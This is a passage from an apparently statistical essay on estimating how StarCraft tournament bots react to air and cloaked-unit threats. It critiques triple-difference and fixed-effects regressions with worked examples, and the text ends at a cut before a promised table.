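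In every window where $\beta_1$ appears, only one player has seen the other's aircraft, so the comparison player is always the attacker. Amos-Binks and Weber interpret their results relative to an agent's average for that time and type of game. Their equation uses the agent's other matches, but it also subtracts whatever the attacker did.

### A worked example with four series

Suppose B sends aircraft against A in one match but not in another, and A never threatens B. The table gives each player's anti-air in points.

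| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened match, A | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Threatened match, B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Unthreatened match, A | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Unthreatened match, B | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The before-after comparison gives 5. A also gains 2 points without a threat, so difference-in-differences across the two matches gives $5-2=3$. B's growth was 1 point higher in the threatened match too, and the triple difference subtracts that as well:

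$$(5-2) - (2-1) = 2$$

The three-way regression on points also gives 2. On the logarithmic scale that Amos-Binks and Weber use, difference-in-differences gives 0.41 and the triple difference gives 0.18.

Whether 2 is better than 3 depends on why B's anti-air grew by an extra point. If both players had more money to spend because the threatened match was quieter, A would have gained the extra point even without seeing any aircraft, so it is right to subtract it.

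But the extra point might be the threat itself. Amos-Binks and Weber list several units, including the mutalisk, the Terran wraith and the Protoss corsair, as both air threats and defences against air threats. They also list the observer as both a cloaking threat and a defence against cloaking. If B builds a mutalisk to attack A, B's measured air defence goes up. That increase doesn't show what A would have built in peace, so subtracting it from A's reaction is a mistake, and 3 was the better answer.

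The error can also make the triple difference too large. The guardian, another Zerg flyer, counts only as a threat. If B spent its money on guardians and postponed its own air defences, it might stay at 2 points in the threatened match instead of rising to 4. B's growth would then be 1 point lower than in the unthreatened match, and the triple difference would be $3-(0-1)=4$.

An analyst can look up what B bought in the recordings. Excluding the double-counted units for both players would stop B's mutalisks from distorting the result, but would also miss a defender that reacts by building mutalisks of its own. Running the regression with and without the window-by-match constants is simpler. Without them, B no longer serves as a comparison in this example, and the regression gives 3. The gap between the two estimates shows how much the result depends on the attacker's behaviour, but not which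 estimate is correct. In a game with three or more players, a player who neither makes nor faces the threat could be a cleaner comparison.

### Estimation by repeated demeaning

A tournament of 11,700 matches, each lasting 20 windows, has 234,000 window-by-match constants alone. Estimating every constant directly could mean inverting a matrix with about 55 billion entries. Analysts who only want $\beta_1$ can avoid this by subtracting averages until the constants are gone. If every agent appeared in every window of every match, one formula would be enough:

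$$\tilde Y_{itg} = Y_{itg} - \bar Y_{it\cdot} - \bar Y_{\cdot tg} - \bar Y_{i\cdot g} + \bar Y_{i\cdot\cdot} + \bar Y_{\cdot t\cdot} + \bar Y_{\cdot\cdot g} - \bar Y_{\cdot\cdot\cdot}$$

A bar marks an average, and each dot marks a dimension averaged over. For instance, $\bar Y_{it\cdot}$ is agent $i$'s average in window $t$ over all matches. The formula subtracts the three pairwise averages. Because these overlap, it then adds back what it has subtracted twice and finally corrects with the overall average. The analyst transforms $W$ in the same way and regresses $\tilde Y$ on $\tilde W$.

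In the worked example, A's 8 points after the sighting become

$$8 - 6.5 - 6 - 5.5 + 4.75 + 5 + 4.25 - 3.75 = 0.25$$

The same steps turn $W = 1$ into 0.125. The other seven cells have the same two values, apart from their signs, so the regression gives $0.25/0.125 = 2$. Fitting seven independent constants to the table's eight numbers leaves one number for estimating the effect.

Real tournament data are incomplete because only two of the 13 bots play in any match, and matches end at different times. Balazsi and colleagues warn that in such data the one-step formula fails to remove all the constants and can cause severe bias. They recommend a "zigzag" procedure. The analyst starts with arbitrary values for the constants, estimates the coefficients, updates each set of constants by averaging what is left over within each group, and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing. Equivalently,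 the analyst can repeatedly subtract the three kinds of pairwise average from $Y$ and $W$ in turn. Each subtraction partly undoes the previous one, but by less in every round.

Two-player matches also make the regression easier to compute. Subtracting one player's outcome from the other's in each window removes all 234,000 window-by-match constants, and subtracting each match's average difference then removes the agent-by-match constants. Only the agent-by-window constants remain. With 13 bots and 20 windows, 228 of these are independent, which is few enough for an ordinary regression.

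This also shows how many constants must be estimated from the data. The tournament would yield 468,000 observations, two for each window of each match. These give 234,000 gaps, and subtracting the averages removes one independent number per match, leaving 222,300. Subtracting the 228 remaining constants leaves 222,072, less than half the original count. Conventional standard errors calculated with 468,000 in place of 222,072 would be about 31% too small.

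In a linear regression, having many constants does not by itself bias $\beta_1$, as long as threats are unrelated to the remainders $\varepsilon$ in every window. But it can cause bias in models for yes-or-no outcomes, such as a logit model that predicts the probability that the agent owns any detector. According to *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (2017), the bias in models with pairwise constants should fade only as all three dimensions grow. In StarCraft, each window-by-match constant is estimated from two observations however many matches the bots play, so part of the bias would remain.

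### Triple differences and trade models

Economists developed the triple difference for cases where they doubt parallel trends. *Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption* (Strezhnev, 2023) explains the method with an early example, Gruber's 1994 study of American states that required health insurance to cover maternity care. Gruber compared people who might have children in states with and without the requirement, before and after it began. He then made the same comparison for people in those states who could not become pregnant, and subtracted the second result from the first. The second group is a placebo because the requirement should not affect it, so any difference there must come from other changes in those states.

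*The Triple Difference Estimator* (Olden and Møen, 2022) shows that the subtraction gives an unbiased estimate even if both difference-in-differences estimates are biased, as long as they have the same bias. In the worked example, A may grow faster in threatened matches for reasons unrelated to the threat, as long as those reasons raise B's growth by the same amount.

Strezhnev points out that this requirement is not weaker than parallel trends. Parallel trends may hold for the threatened group and fail in the placebo group, in which case subtracting the placebo biases an estimate that was correct. B's mutalisk is an example. The player who builds the aircraft is a poor placebo for the player who sees them, unlike people who cannot become pregnant, who are a convincing placebo for maternity cover.

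The tournament equation also has the same form as a standard model of international trade. *(Debiased) Inference for Fixed Effects Estimators with Three-Dimensional Panel and Network Data* (2025) lists the constants that trade economists typically use, and each has a counterpart in StarCraft.

| Trade | StarCraft | What the trade constant removes, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter by year | Agent by window | A boom in one country's exports to everyone |
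| Importer by year | Match by window | A recession that cuts one country's purchases from everyone |
| Exporter by importer | Agent by match | The distance between two countries |

A trade agreement takes the place of the threat, and the regression estimates whether trade between the two partners grew more than one would expect from the exporter's total sales, the importer's total purchases and the usual level of trade between them.

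Despite the resemblance, trade data involve many more parties than a StarCraft game. Trade datasets typically cover a few dozen countries, as Balázsi and colleagues note, so an importer's constant for a given year can reflect purchases from many exporters, most of which may have nothing to do with the agreement. In StarCraft, the corresponding constant reflects interactions with only one other player. The equal-bias assumption may not hold even with the richer trade data. When Strezhnev reanalysed a study of whether membership of the World Trade Organization and its predecessor increased trade, his placebo tests suggested that the assumption was probably violated.

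Strezhnev also showed that, with many units and periods, the regression averages over comparisons like the one in the worked example, each with two agents, two windows and two matches. There is always a threat in the first of the eight observations, but there may also be one in some of the other seven. For example, B might see A's aircraft in the second match and react to them, so the estimate would mix B's reaction with A's. If every agent always reacted by the same amount, the regression would still recover that amount, but it may not give a sensible average when reactions differ between agents or grow during a match.

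## Theory of threats that arrive at different times

An opponent might show its first aircraft in window 12 of one match and window 20 of the next, which economists call staggered timing. Reactions also build up over time, because a bot that orders turrets when it sees aircraft has more of them a minute later. When threats are staggered and reactions grow, a regression with a single coefficient for the threat can give a badly wrong estimate even if parallel trends holds exactly.

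### A negative estimate from positive reactions

Suppose a bot plays the same opponent twice and would own no anti-air in either match if it never saw aircraft. It first sees aircraft in window 2 of one match (the early match) and in window 3 of the other (the late match).

| Anti-air points | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early match (aircraft from window 2) | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Late match (aircraft from window 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

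In the match where aircraft appear early, the bot's reaction is 1 point at first and then 5 points. In the match where they appear late, it is 1 point. The average reaction is 2.33 points, but a two-way regression with a constant for each match and each window gives −1. An analyst who trusted that estimate would wrongly conclude that the bot cuts its air defences when it sees aircraft.

de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a survey of this problem, show where such a number comes from. With two series and three periods, the coefficient is the average of two difference-in-differences estimates:

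- From window 1 to window 2, the early match changes and the late match is the baseline: $(1-0)-(0-0)=1$.
- From window 2 to window 3, the late match changes and the early match is the baseline: $(1-0)-(5-1)=-3$.

The comparison between windows 1 and 2 is valid because the bot has not yet seen aircraft in the late match. Between windows 2 and 3, the early match gains 4 points because the bot's reaction is still growing. The calculation subtracts those 4 points as if they were ordinary growth, which makes the second comparison invalid. The two comparisons give estimates of 1 and −3, which average to −1.

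The three-way regression has the same problem. If the opponent never sees a threat and its anti-air stays constant, subtracting its holdings doesn't change the estimate, so the three-way coefficient is also −1.

### Negative weights

Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the same thing happens with any number of series. If a threat stays on once it appears, the two-way coefficient is a weighted average of difference-in-differences estimates, each comparing a series in which the threat appears with a baseline series whose status doesn't change. Some baselines are unthreatened throughout, and others are already under threat. Borusyak and Jaravel called comparisons with the second kind "forbidden comparisons".

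We can also write the coefficient in terms of the reactions themselves. In the example,

$$\hat\beta = 1 \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 = -1$$

The first term is the early match's reaction in window 2, the second is the late match's reaction in window 3, and the third is the early match's reaction in window 3. The third term has a negative weight, so a stronger reaction in the early match during window 3 lowers the estimate.

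de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille derived the general weights in an earlier paper, *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018), which appeared in a journal in 2020. If every match has the same number of windows, the weight on the reaction in window $t$ of match $g$ is proportional to

$$1 - \bar W_g - \bar W_t + \bar W$$

Here $\bar W_g$ is the share of match $g$ that the agent spends under threat, $\bar W_t$ is the share of matches under threat in window $t$, and $\bar W$ is the share of all windows under threat. The weight is negative when $\bar W_g + \bar W_t$ exceeds $1 + \bar W$. This is most likely late in matches where the threat came early, which is also when a reaction that grows over time is largest.

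Amos-Binks and Weber report that about 27% of the windows they examined came after the first aircraft was built. If we use that as a rough value for $\bar W$, a match that spends 80% of its windows under threat gets negative weights in any window where more than 47% of matches are under threat. The true $\bar W$ would be somewhat lower, because agents see aircraft only after opponents build them.

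The problem can be large in real data. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille re-examined a study of whether newspapers increased turnout in American elections. The original regression, which is closely related to the two-way fixed effects regression, gave negative weights to 4,605 of 10,077 effects. It estimated that one more newspaper raised turnout by 0.26 percentage points, whereas an estimator that avoids invalid comparisons gave 0.43.

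### Which comparisons enter the three-way regression

Strezhnev extended Goodman-Bacon's result to triple differences like the one between A and B in the previous section. The primary part of each triple difference is the difference-in-differences estimate for A across two matches, where A has seen the threat in only one. The placebo part is the same calculation for B.

The primary part is valid if its other window comes before A has seen the threat in either match, and invalid if A has seen the threat in both matches by then, as in the example above. The placebo part is valid only if B has seen no threat in any of its four observations.

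An invalid placebo alone can reverse the sign of a result. Suppose A sees aircraft in window 11 of match 1 and adds 2 points of anti-air. In match 2, it sees none and adds nothing. The primary estimate is correctly 2. But B has seen A's aircraft since window 8 of match 1, and its own anti-air rises from 4 to 7 points between windows 10 and 11. In match 2, B sees no aircraft and adds nothing. The placebo estimate is 3, so the triple difference is $2-3=-1$, although both bots reacted by building more anti-air.

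If B's reaction had stayed at 4 points, the placebo would have been zero and the answer would have been correct. However, reactions that stay constant over time do not always give the correct answer. Suppose instead that B first sees aircraft in window 11 of both matches, and adds 4 points in match 1 and 1 point in match 2. The placebo is again 3 and the triple difference is again −1, because B reacted more strongly in match 1 than in match 2.

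The bias disappears if we also assume that the reaction is the same for every agent, in every match and in every window after the sighting. The treated observations in a placebo then either cancel or contribute another copy of the same effect, which the regression's weights allow for. This assumption is very strong for a StarCraft tournament, since it requires a bot with a fixed script to react as much as one that adapts.

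The three-way regression can be biased where the two-way regression is not. Suppose that in each match, A sees aircraft either in window 12 or not at all, and B sees them either in window 16 or not at all. Neither bot's threats are staggered, so a two-way regression on A's matches alone would be unbiased under parallel trends. The three-way regression would still use B's reactions as placebos for A. If B never sees a threat, all the placebos are valid, and the only invalid comparisons left are primary ones.

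Strezhnev assumes complete data, with every agent present in every match and window. His formula therefore applies to two bots whose matches are all the same length, but not to a whole tournament, where missing observations change the weights.

His reanalysis of World Trade Organization membership shows how much the invalid comparisons can matter. In data on 163 countries from 1946 to 2003, the three-way regression estimated that joint membership raised log imports by 0.054, or about 6%. A method that used only untreated observations as the baseline gave 0.169, or about 18%. We would expect such a gap if the benefits of membership build up over the years. The standard error also rose, from 0.025 to 0.063. A tournament would need roughly six times as many matches to offset a similar loss of precision.

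### Separate effects for each window since the threat

A single coefficient mixes early and late reactions, so an obvious remedy is to estimate a separate coefficient for each window, starting with the sighting window. Economists call this an event-study regression. In the example, it gives 1 and 5, which are correct only because the bot's initial reaction was 1 in both matches.

If the bot had added 3 points in the late match instead of 1, the regression would still estimate an initial reaction of 1 from the early match. It would count the late match's other 2 points as ordinary growth in window 3, and so estimate the early match's second reaction as $5-2=3$. Sun and Abraham proved in 2021 that this contamination is general. It also affects the coefficients for windows before the sighting, which makes them an unreliable test of parallel trends when reactions differ between matches. Hsieh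 (2026), in *Stacked Triple Differences*, found the same contamination in event-study regressions with three-way fixed effects.

Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, also from 2021, avoids it by choosing the baseline first. With match data, an analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Take one bot's matches against one opponent and group them by the window $c$ in which the bot first saw the threat.
2. For each group, calculate the average change in mitigation from window $c-1$ to window $c+\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of windows since the sighting.
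3. Calculate the same change in matches where the bot has not seen the threat by window $c+\ell$, and subtract it.
4. Average the results across groups for each $\ell$, with weights that the analyst chooses.

In symbols, the estimate for one group is

$$\text{DiD}_{c,\ell} = (\bar Y_{c,c+\ell} - \bar Y_{c,c-1}) - (\bar Y_{n,c+\ell} - \bar Y_{n,c-1})$$

where $n$ marks the comparison matches. These can be matches in which the threat never appears, or can also include those in which it has not appeared yet. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille note that including the not-yet-threatened cases makes the comparison group larger and that researchers sometimes drop the never-threatened ones as too different. In StarCraft, many never-threatened matches could be quick ground attacks that end before anyone builds aircraft.

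In the worked example, this method uses the late match as the baseline and recovers the early match's initial reaction of 1. It cannot estimate either match's reaction in window 3 because no unthreatened match remains.

The same loss occurs on a larger scale in a tournament. Suppose a bot first sees aircraft in window 12 of 50 matches, window 16 of 40 matches and window 20 of 30 matches. All of these matches run to window 30, so they contain 1,880 windows under threat. If every match in the tournament is eventually threatened, every comparison must stop at window 19. The first group then provides 8 usable windows per match, the second 4 and the third none, which leaves 560 windows, or 30% of the total.

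Adding 30 never-threatened matches that also run to window 30 makes all 1,880 windows usable, but fewer matches remain for comparison over time. The group threatened in window 12 has 100 comparison matches through window 15, 60 through window 19 and 30 after that. If 20 of the never-threatened matches ended before window 20, only 10 would remain from then on.

An analyst can keep anticipation out of the baseline by excluding each not-yet-threatened match for the last few windows before its own sighting, but this leaves less data.

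### Imputing the untreated outcome

Imputation serves the same purpose by predicting $Y(0)$ directly. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, among others, proposed fitting the constants only to observations without a threat, then using them to predict what would have happened in the other observations if there had been no threat. Strezhnev recommends this approach for triple differences and used it to obtain the larger trade estimate.

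With match data, the analyst first excludes every observation with $W_{itg}=1$ and estimates $\alpha_{it}$, $\gamma_{tg}$ and $\delta_{ig}$ from the rest. The predicted $Y(0)$ for a threatened observation is the sum of its three constants. Subtracting this prediction from the recorded mitigation gives an estimated effect for that agent, window and match. The analyst can then average these effects by bot, opponent or time since the sighting.

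In the example from the section on the three-way regression, A's anti-air rose from 3 to 8 points in the threatened match, while B's rose by 2. A's anti-air normally rose by 1 point more than B's. Imputation therefore predicts that A would have had $3+2+1=6$ points without the threat, so the estimated effect is 2, the same as the triple difference.

The three sets of constants determine which observations the analyst can use:

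- The agent-by-match constant needs at least one window before the sighting. If the agent sees aircraft in the first recorded window, the match provides no estimate for that agent.
- The agent-by-window constant needs other matches in which the agent reaches that window without seeing the threat.
- The window-by-match constant needs a player in the same match who has not yet seen a threat.

The last requirement forces the analyst to discard a lot of data in a two-player game. Once both players have seen a threat, neither can serve as the other's baseline, so the rest of the match is unusable. Before that, the baseline is still the attacker, a problem that imputation does not solve. Removing the window-by-match constants would avoid this problem and keep more data.

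Imputation and Callaway and Sant'Anna's method also use different starting points. With one threatened match, imputation compares the later windows with the average of all the earlier ones, while Callaway and Sant'Anna use only the last window before the sighting. Averaging usually makes the estimate more precise, but it adds more bias if the threatened match's lead over its baseline would have grown steadily anyway. Suppose the lead would have grown by half a point per window and the sighting comes in window 12. Using window 11 as the starting point adds 0.5 points of bias to the estimate for window 12, while using the average of windows 1 to 11 adds 3 points, because that average is centred on window 6.

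de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille point out that imputation does better when the problem is anticipation shortly before the event. That is an advantage for estimating the total effect of the threat, but for the reaction alone the last window before the sighting is the better starting point.

### Software and stacked comparisons

*Using did_multiplegt_dyn to Estimate Event-Study Effects in Complex Designs* (de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a command for the statistics programs Stata and R that carries out these steps. The command takes an outcome, which here would be the logged mitigation, along with a series identifier (the match), a time period (the window) and a treatment ($W$). Running it separately for each pairing of bot and opponent ensures that every baseline comes from the same pairing.

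For a threat that stays on, the command follows the four steps above, using every match that is still unthreatened as the baseline. It also finds the last window in which a match still has a comparison and ignores later windows. In the 120-match example without never-threatened matches, the last usable window would be window 19.

The command can also handle treatments that vary in size or switch off. An analyst could replace $W$ with the number of enemy aircraft in view and compare matches that started with the same number. The results would describe the effect of having faced more aircraft over several windows, even if some had since left. The standard errors rely on the series being independent of one another, which is doubtful for bots that learn between rounds.

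The guide's formulas are for ordinary difference-in-differences, but Strezhnev notes that such methods are easy to adapt when the placebo group is never treated. The outcome becomes the difference between the two groups. For a tournament, this means using A's logged mitigation minus B's and keeping only matches in which B never sees a threat. This would exclude many matches between two bots that both tend to build aircraft.

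Hsieh offers another way to estimate triple differences, called stacking. The analyst builds a small dataset for each sighting window. For window 12, the dataset might contain matches in which A first sees aircraft in that window and matches in which A sees none until after window 16, with both players' holdings in each match. B must again face no threats. The analyst then joins the datasets and runs one regression in which each dataset has its own constants.

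Every weight is then positive and depends on how many observations each dataset contains, and parallel trends only have to hold within each dataset, but the estimates are less precise. In a study of vaccine programmes and child mortality, stacking reduced the estimated effect by about a third, whereas imputation had tripled the trade estimate. Invalid comparisons can therefore make an effect look too large or too small.

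### When the simple regression is safe

If every reaction is the same size and appears immediately, invalid comparisons don't bias the estimate, and the simple regression is usually more precise because it uses more data. If reactions differ between matches but each stays constant after the sighting, the two-way regression still estimates a weighted average of them with no negative weights. A bot that builds two turrets in the first window after the sighting and then stops would have a roughly constant reaction, but one that keeps adding turrets would not.

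*When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) gives a looser rule, that the regression is probably unbiased if effects develop over time in the same way in every group. This rule is right for a regression with a separate coefficient for each window since the threat, but wrong for one with a single coefficient. In the worked example, both matches are consistent with a reaction of 1 followed by 5, yet the single coefficient is −1.

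The two-way regression is also safe if every threatened match is first threatened in the same window. When threats start in different windows, including matches that are never threatened helps a lot. The table starts with the two matches in the example and adds matches in which the bot always has zero anti-air.

| Never-threatened matches added | Weight on early match, window 2 | Weight on early match, window 3 | Weight on late match, window 3 | Estimate |
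|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 1.86 |
| Very many | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Adding one never-threatened match removes the negative weight, but the estimate never reaches the true average of 2.33. Even with very many such matches, the late match gets half of the total weight, although it contains only one of the three reactions.

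Analysts can check the weights before trusting an estimate. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) recommends plotting them and then dropping the last periods, or keeping only a fixed number of periods after treatment, until no treated observation has a negative weight. Dropping window 3 from the example gives an estimate of 1, which correctly measures the initial reaction but leaves out its later growth.

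Some econometricians think the concern about negative weights has gone too far. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of these methods, argues that negative weights are not "necessarily disqualifying", because parallel trends is itself only an approximation and discarding data has its own drawbacks. This argument is reasonable when the aim is to estimate the size of an effect with as little error as possible. It is weaker for a study like Amos-Binks and Weber's, which uses the sign and significance of one coefficient to decide whether a bot reacts at all.

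## Observational evidence from the 2020 StarCraft tournament

Amos-Binks and Weber ran the three-way regression on data from the 2020 AIIDE tournament for two kinds of threat, aircraft and cloaked units. They describe this as a novel application of established causal methods, and no later study appears to have used the same estimator on game-playing agents. The results cover 13 bots as they played in 2020.

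### What the recordings contain

Thirteen bots form 78 pairs, so at 150 matches per pair the tournament would have had 11,700 matches. Technical problems prevented a few, which left 11,695 recordings. Amos-Binks and Weber wrote a program that stopped every 720 frames, or 30 seconds, and listed all the units each player had on the map. They discarded everything before frame 6,000, about four minutes into the match, because no air or cloaked attack is possible that early. That left 240,023 observations, or about ten per player per match, which suggests that the average match lasted around nine minutes.

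| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of everything the agent owns | 7,305 | 8,087 |
| Value of its anti-air units | 1,324 | 2,930 |
| Value of its detectors | 226 | 547 |
| Share of windows after the first air threat | 27.4% | 44.6% |
| Share of windows after the first cloaked threat | 22.2% | 41.5% |

Detectors are units that reveal cloaked ones. The paper labels the second and third rows "Air Units" and "Cloak Units", but the surrounding text indicates that they give the value of the units that counter them. If so, anti-air units make up about 18% of an average agent's assets and detectors only 3%.

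The paper's definition of mitigation includes everything an agent has spent up to a given moment, but the recordings show only what is still on the map. An agent that builds four turrets and loses three is therefore recorded as having one. If aircraft destroy the guns an agent built to stop them, part of its reaction disappears from the data.

### The estimates

Amos-Binks and Weber ran the regression for each threat with and without the lead, the term that estimates anticipation. Standard errors are in brackets.

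| Threat | Version | After the sighting | Last window before it | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloaked units | Without the lead | 4.13 (0.01) | | 0.55 |
| Cloaked units | With the lead | 4.26 (0.01) | 3.07 (0.04) | 0.57 |
| Aircraft | Without the lead | 0.30 (0.25) | | 0.32 |
| Aircraft | With the lead | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.33 |

All six coefficients are significant at the 1% level. Amos-Binks and Weber conclude that the average agent anticipates and reacts to both threats. In their plot of the cloaking result, which removes the constants and controls, the value of detectors jumps at the sighting.

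One of the standard errors is inconsistent with the stars marking its coefficient as significant at the 1% level. The coefficient is 0.30 and the standard error is 0.25, so their ratio is 1.2, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.23. Significance at the 1% level requires a ratio of about 2.6. The 0.25 is probably a misprint, since the other air regression has a standard error of 0.02 for nearly the same coefficient. If 0.25 is correct, the paper's main estimate for aircraft is not statistically significant.

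### Why 4.13 is not an increase of 413%

Amos-Binks and Weber interpret 4.13 as a roughly 413% increase in the value of detectors, and 0.30 as a 30% increase in anti-air. Multiplying a logarithmic coefficient by 100 is a common shortcut, but it is accurate only for small changes. The exact conversion, $e^{\beta}-1$, gives 35% for anti-air, close to the paper's figure, and about 6,100% for detectors, roughly 15 times the paper's figure.

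An increase of 6,100% isn't believable as a description of typical behaviour either. It would multiply an agent's detectors by about 62, raising the average holding from 226 points to about 14,000, nearly twice the average value of everything an agent owned.

The likely explanation is that many agents own no detectors before they need them. A percentage increase from zero is undefined, but $\ln(1+Y)$ still produces a number, which depends on the units of $Y$. *Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) proves that if a treatment changes how often the outcome is zero, an analyst can get an effect of any size by changing the units.

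Suppose an agent plays ten matches. In nine, it builds one detector if the threat appears and none otherwise. In the tenth, it owns one detector either way. The threat raises the average number of detectors from 0.1 to 1, an increase of 900%. The table shows what the logarithmic estimate would be on three scales.

| Points per detector | Estimate on $\ln(1+Y)$ | Multiplied by 100 | Exact conversion |
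|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 62% | 87% |
| 100 | 4.15 | 415% | about 6,300% |
| 10,000 | 8.29 | 829% | about 398,000% |

The agent does the same thing in all three rows, and none of the percentages is close to 900%. With 100 points per detector, the estimate is very close to the published 4.13, so bots that mostly went from no detector to one could have produced the whole cloaking result. The paper reports that the total is sometimes zero but not how often, so the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

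Chen and Roth also derive a rule of thumb. Multiplying the units by a large factor $a$ changes the estimate by about $\ln(a)$ times the treatment's effect on the share of non-zero outcomes. Between the last two rows of the table, the rule gives a change of 4.6 × 0.9, or about 4.1. They checked the rule by multiplying each outcome by 100, as if converting dollars to cents, in ten published economics studies that used a similar transformation. In five of the ten, the estimate changed by more than its original size. In one of those five, the treatment raised the share of non-zero outcomes by 5.5 percentage points, and the estimate went from 0.20 to 0.45.

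The zeros also make the two threats impossible to compare, so the figures of 4.13 for cloaked units and 0.30 for aircraft do not show that bots react more strongly to cloaked units. Missile turrets, photon cannons and spore colonies are on both of the paper's lists of countering units, so a single purchase can count towards both outcomes. Suppose an agent has no detectors and 1,000 points of anti-air, mostly ordinary infantry, and it builds one turret worth 100 points. Its logged detectors rise by 4.62 and its logged anti-air by 0.10, so the same turret has almost 50 times as large an effect in the cloaking analysis.

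The sign of the cloaking estimate is more informative than its size. Chen and Roth show that as the outcome is scaled to larger values, the test of significance approaches a test of whether the treatment changes the share of non-zero outcomes. In a game where units cost about a hundred points, the three-star significance of the 4.13 estimate may mostly mean that more agents own at least one detector after seeing a cloaked unit. That would still be a meaningful reaction, because an agent without a detector cannot attack cloaked units.

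An analyst could measure this directly by replacing the outcome with a yes-or-no variable for owning any detector. To measure the size of the reaction, Chen and Roth suggest expressing the average change in points as a percentage of the average without treatment, which researchers can often estimate with Poisson regression. In the ten-match example, that percentage is 900% regardless of the units.

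### Air defences are higher before the sighting than after it

When the regression includes the lead, the reaction is the coefficient after the sighting minus the one before it. The paper does not report this difference, but it can be calculated from the published coefficients as 1.19 for cloaking and −0.51 for aircraft. Nearly three quarters of the cloaking gap between threatened agents and their baseline existed before the sighting. Air defences were about 40% lower relative to the baseline after the sighting than just before it. This is hard to reconcile with "panic buying", the term the developer of the bot McRave used when Amos-Binks and Weber explained their definition of reaction to him.

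The bots may still have reacted to aircraft. The coefficient after the sighting is an average over the rest of the match, and an agent could build air defences immediately and then lose them in battle. Threats that arrive at different times, combined with reactions that grow over time, could also pull the coefficient down. Separate estimates for each window after the sighting would show whether air defences rose at first and then fell, but the paper reports only the average.

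The positive lead coefficients also have several possible explanations. Amos-Binks and Weber conclude that an agent must have used some information in that window to anticipate the threat. That information could come from scouting or from memory of earlier matches. According to *AIIDE 2020*, 11 of the 13 bots wrote files during the tournament. PurpleWave recorded the strategies it recognised in its opponents, and its code included preparations for specific opponents. BananaBrain started the tournament with data on six opponents, and Microwave with data on all 12. Scott, who compiled the list, warns that a bot does not necessarily use what it writes.

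A bot with such knowledge could produce a lead coefficient without detecting anything during the match. Suppose one opponent always shows its first aircraft in window 12, and the bot has learned to build turrets in window 11 against that opponent only. The agent-by-window constant averages over all 12 opponents, so it absorbs only about a twelfth of the increase, and most of the rest goes into the lead coefficient. The bot would have built the same turrets even if the opponent had not used aircraft in that match.

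It is also unclear when the threat begins in the data. The paper defines it as starting at the first sighting, but its description of the data counts windows after the first threatening unit "is created". The standard deviations of those two shares match those of a yes-or-no variable, so the shares may be averages of the treatment indicator. In that case, the lead would mark the window before the opponent built its first aircraft, and the "reaction" coefficient would include a period when the defender could not see the threat.

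The timing of sightings is also unclear for cloaked units. By the paper's definition, a defender observes a cloaked unit as soon as it enters visible ground, even if the defender has no detector. If the program instead recorded a sighting only once the unit was revealed, defenders would necessarily own a detector at every sighting. That could create a jump in detectors even if defenders did not react. The code would settle both questions about timing, but the paper has only an unfilled placeholder, "Author's Github", where the link should be.

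### The printed equation and the reported fit

The missing code matters even more for the constants. Amos-Binks and Weber argue that their fixed effects remove regular build orders, so an agent that "coincidentally" builds turrets when aircraft arrive does not count as reacting. That argument holds only if the regression included the constants in the printed equation, and the reported results make this doubtful.

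The program recorded both players, so the 240,023 observations cover about 120,000 windows of matches, each with its own constant. There is also a constant for each of the two agents in each of the 11,695 matches, which adds 23,390 and brings the total to roughly 143,000. The agent-by-window constants add at most about 1,500 more. Some of these constants overlap, which leaves about 132,000 independent ones, or 55% of the number of observations.

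R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression accounts for. If every agent's mitigation were random noise, a regression with 132,000 independent constants and 240,023 observations would still have an expected R² of about 0.55. Real mitigation is much more predictable than noise, because a bot's holdings carry over from one window to the next and many bots follow similar build orders in every match, so the R² should be well above 0.55. The paper reports 0.55 and 0.57 for cloaking and only 0.32 and 0.33 for aircraft.

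The paper's formula for the number of constants is $(I-1)(T-1)+(I-1)(G-1)+(G-1)(T-1)$, where $I$ is the number of agents, $T$ the number of windows and $G$ the number of matches. It does not help here because it suits complete data, in which all 13 bots take part in every match. With 11,695 matches, it gives more constants than observations even if no match had more than 11 windows.

These R² values could have innocent explanations. Many statistics programs report a "within" R², which measures how much the other variables explain of the variation left after removing the constants. Here those variables are the threat indicator, the lead, and the value of everything the agent owns. That value includes the agent's countering units, so it should explain a good deal. Alternatively, the programs may have printed an adjusted R², which includes a penalty for the number of constants. An adjusted R²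 of 0.32 would correspond to an ordinary R² of about 0.69, and 0.55 to 0.80, both plausible for the printed equation.

The regression may instead have contained fewer constants, for instance only one for each agent, one for each window and one for each match. This would be more worrying, because those constants would not remove each bot's own build order. The paper does not give enough detail to tell which of these explanations is correct.

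The standard errors for cloaking are also surprisingly small. The paper clusters them by player, so they should reflect how much reactions vary between bots (having only 13 bots is a separate problem). If all 13 bots had equal weight, a standard error of 0.01 would mean that their reactions had a standard deviation of only about 0.04. Zerg bots alone make this implausible. Every Zerg player starts with an overlord, a unit that detects cloaked units, and builds more as its army grows. To match the average increase of 4.13, a Zerg bot with 500 points of overlords would have to reach about 31,000 points, while a bot with no detectors would have to reach only about 61. Some bots must have reacted much less than the average on this scale and others much more.

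### Aircraft that also count as air defence

If the regression did include all the printed constants, the air estimate may be small because some aircraft count as both threats and air defences, which raises the attacker's side of the comparison. The table sorts the paper's threats by whether they also count as countering units.

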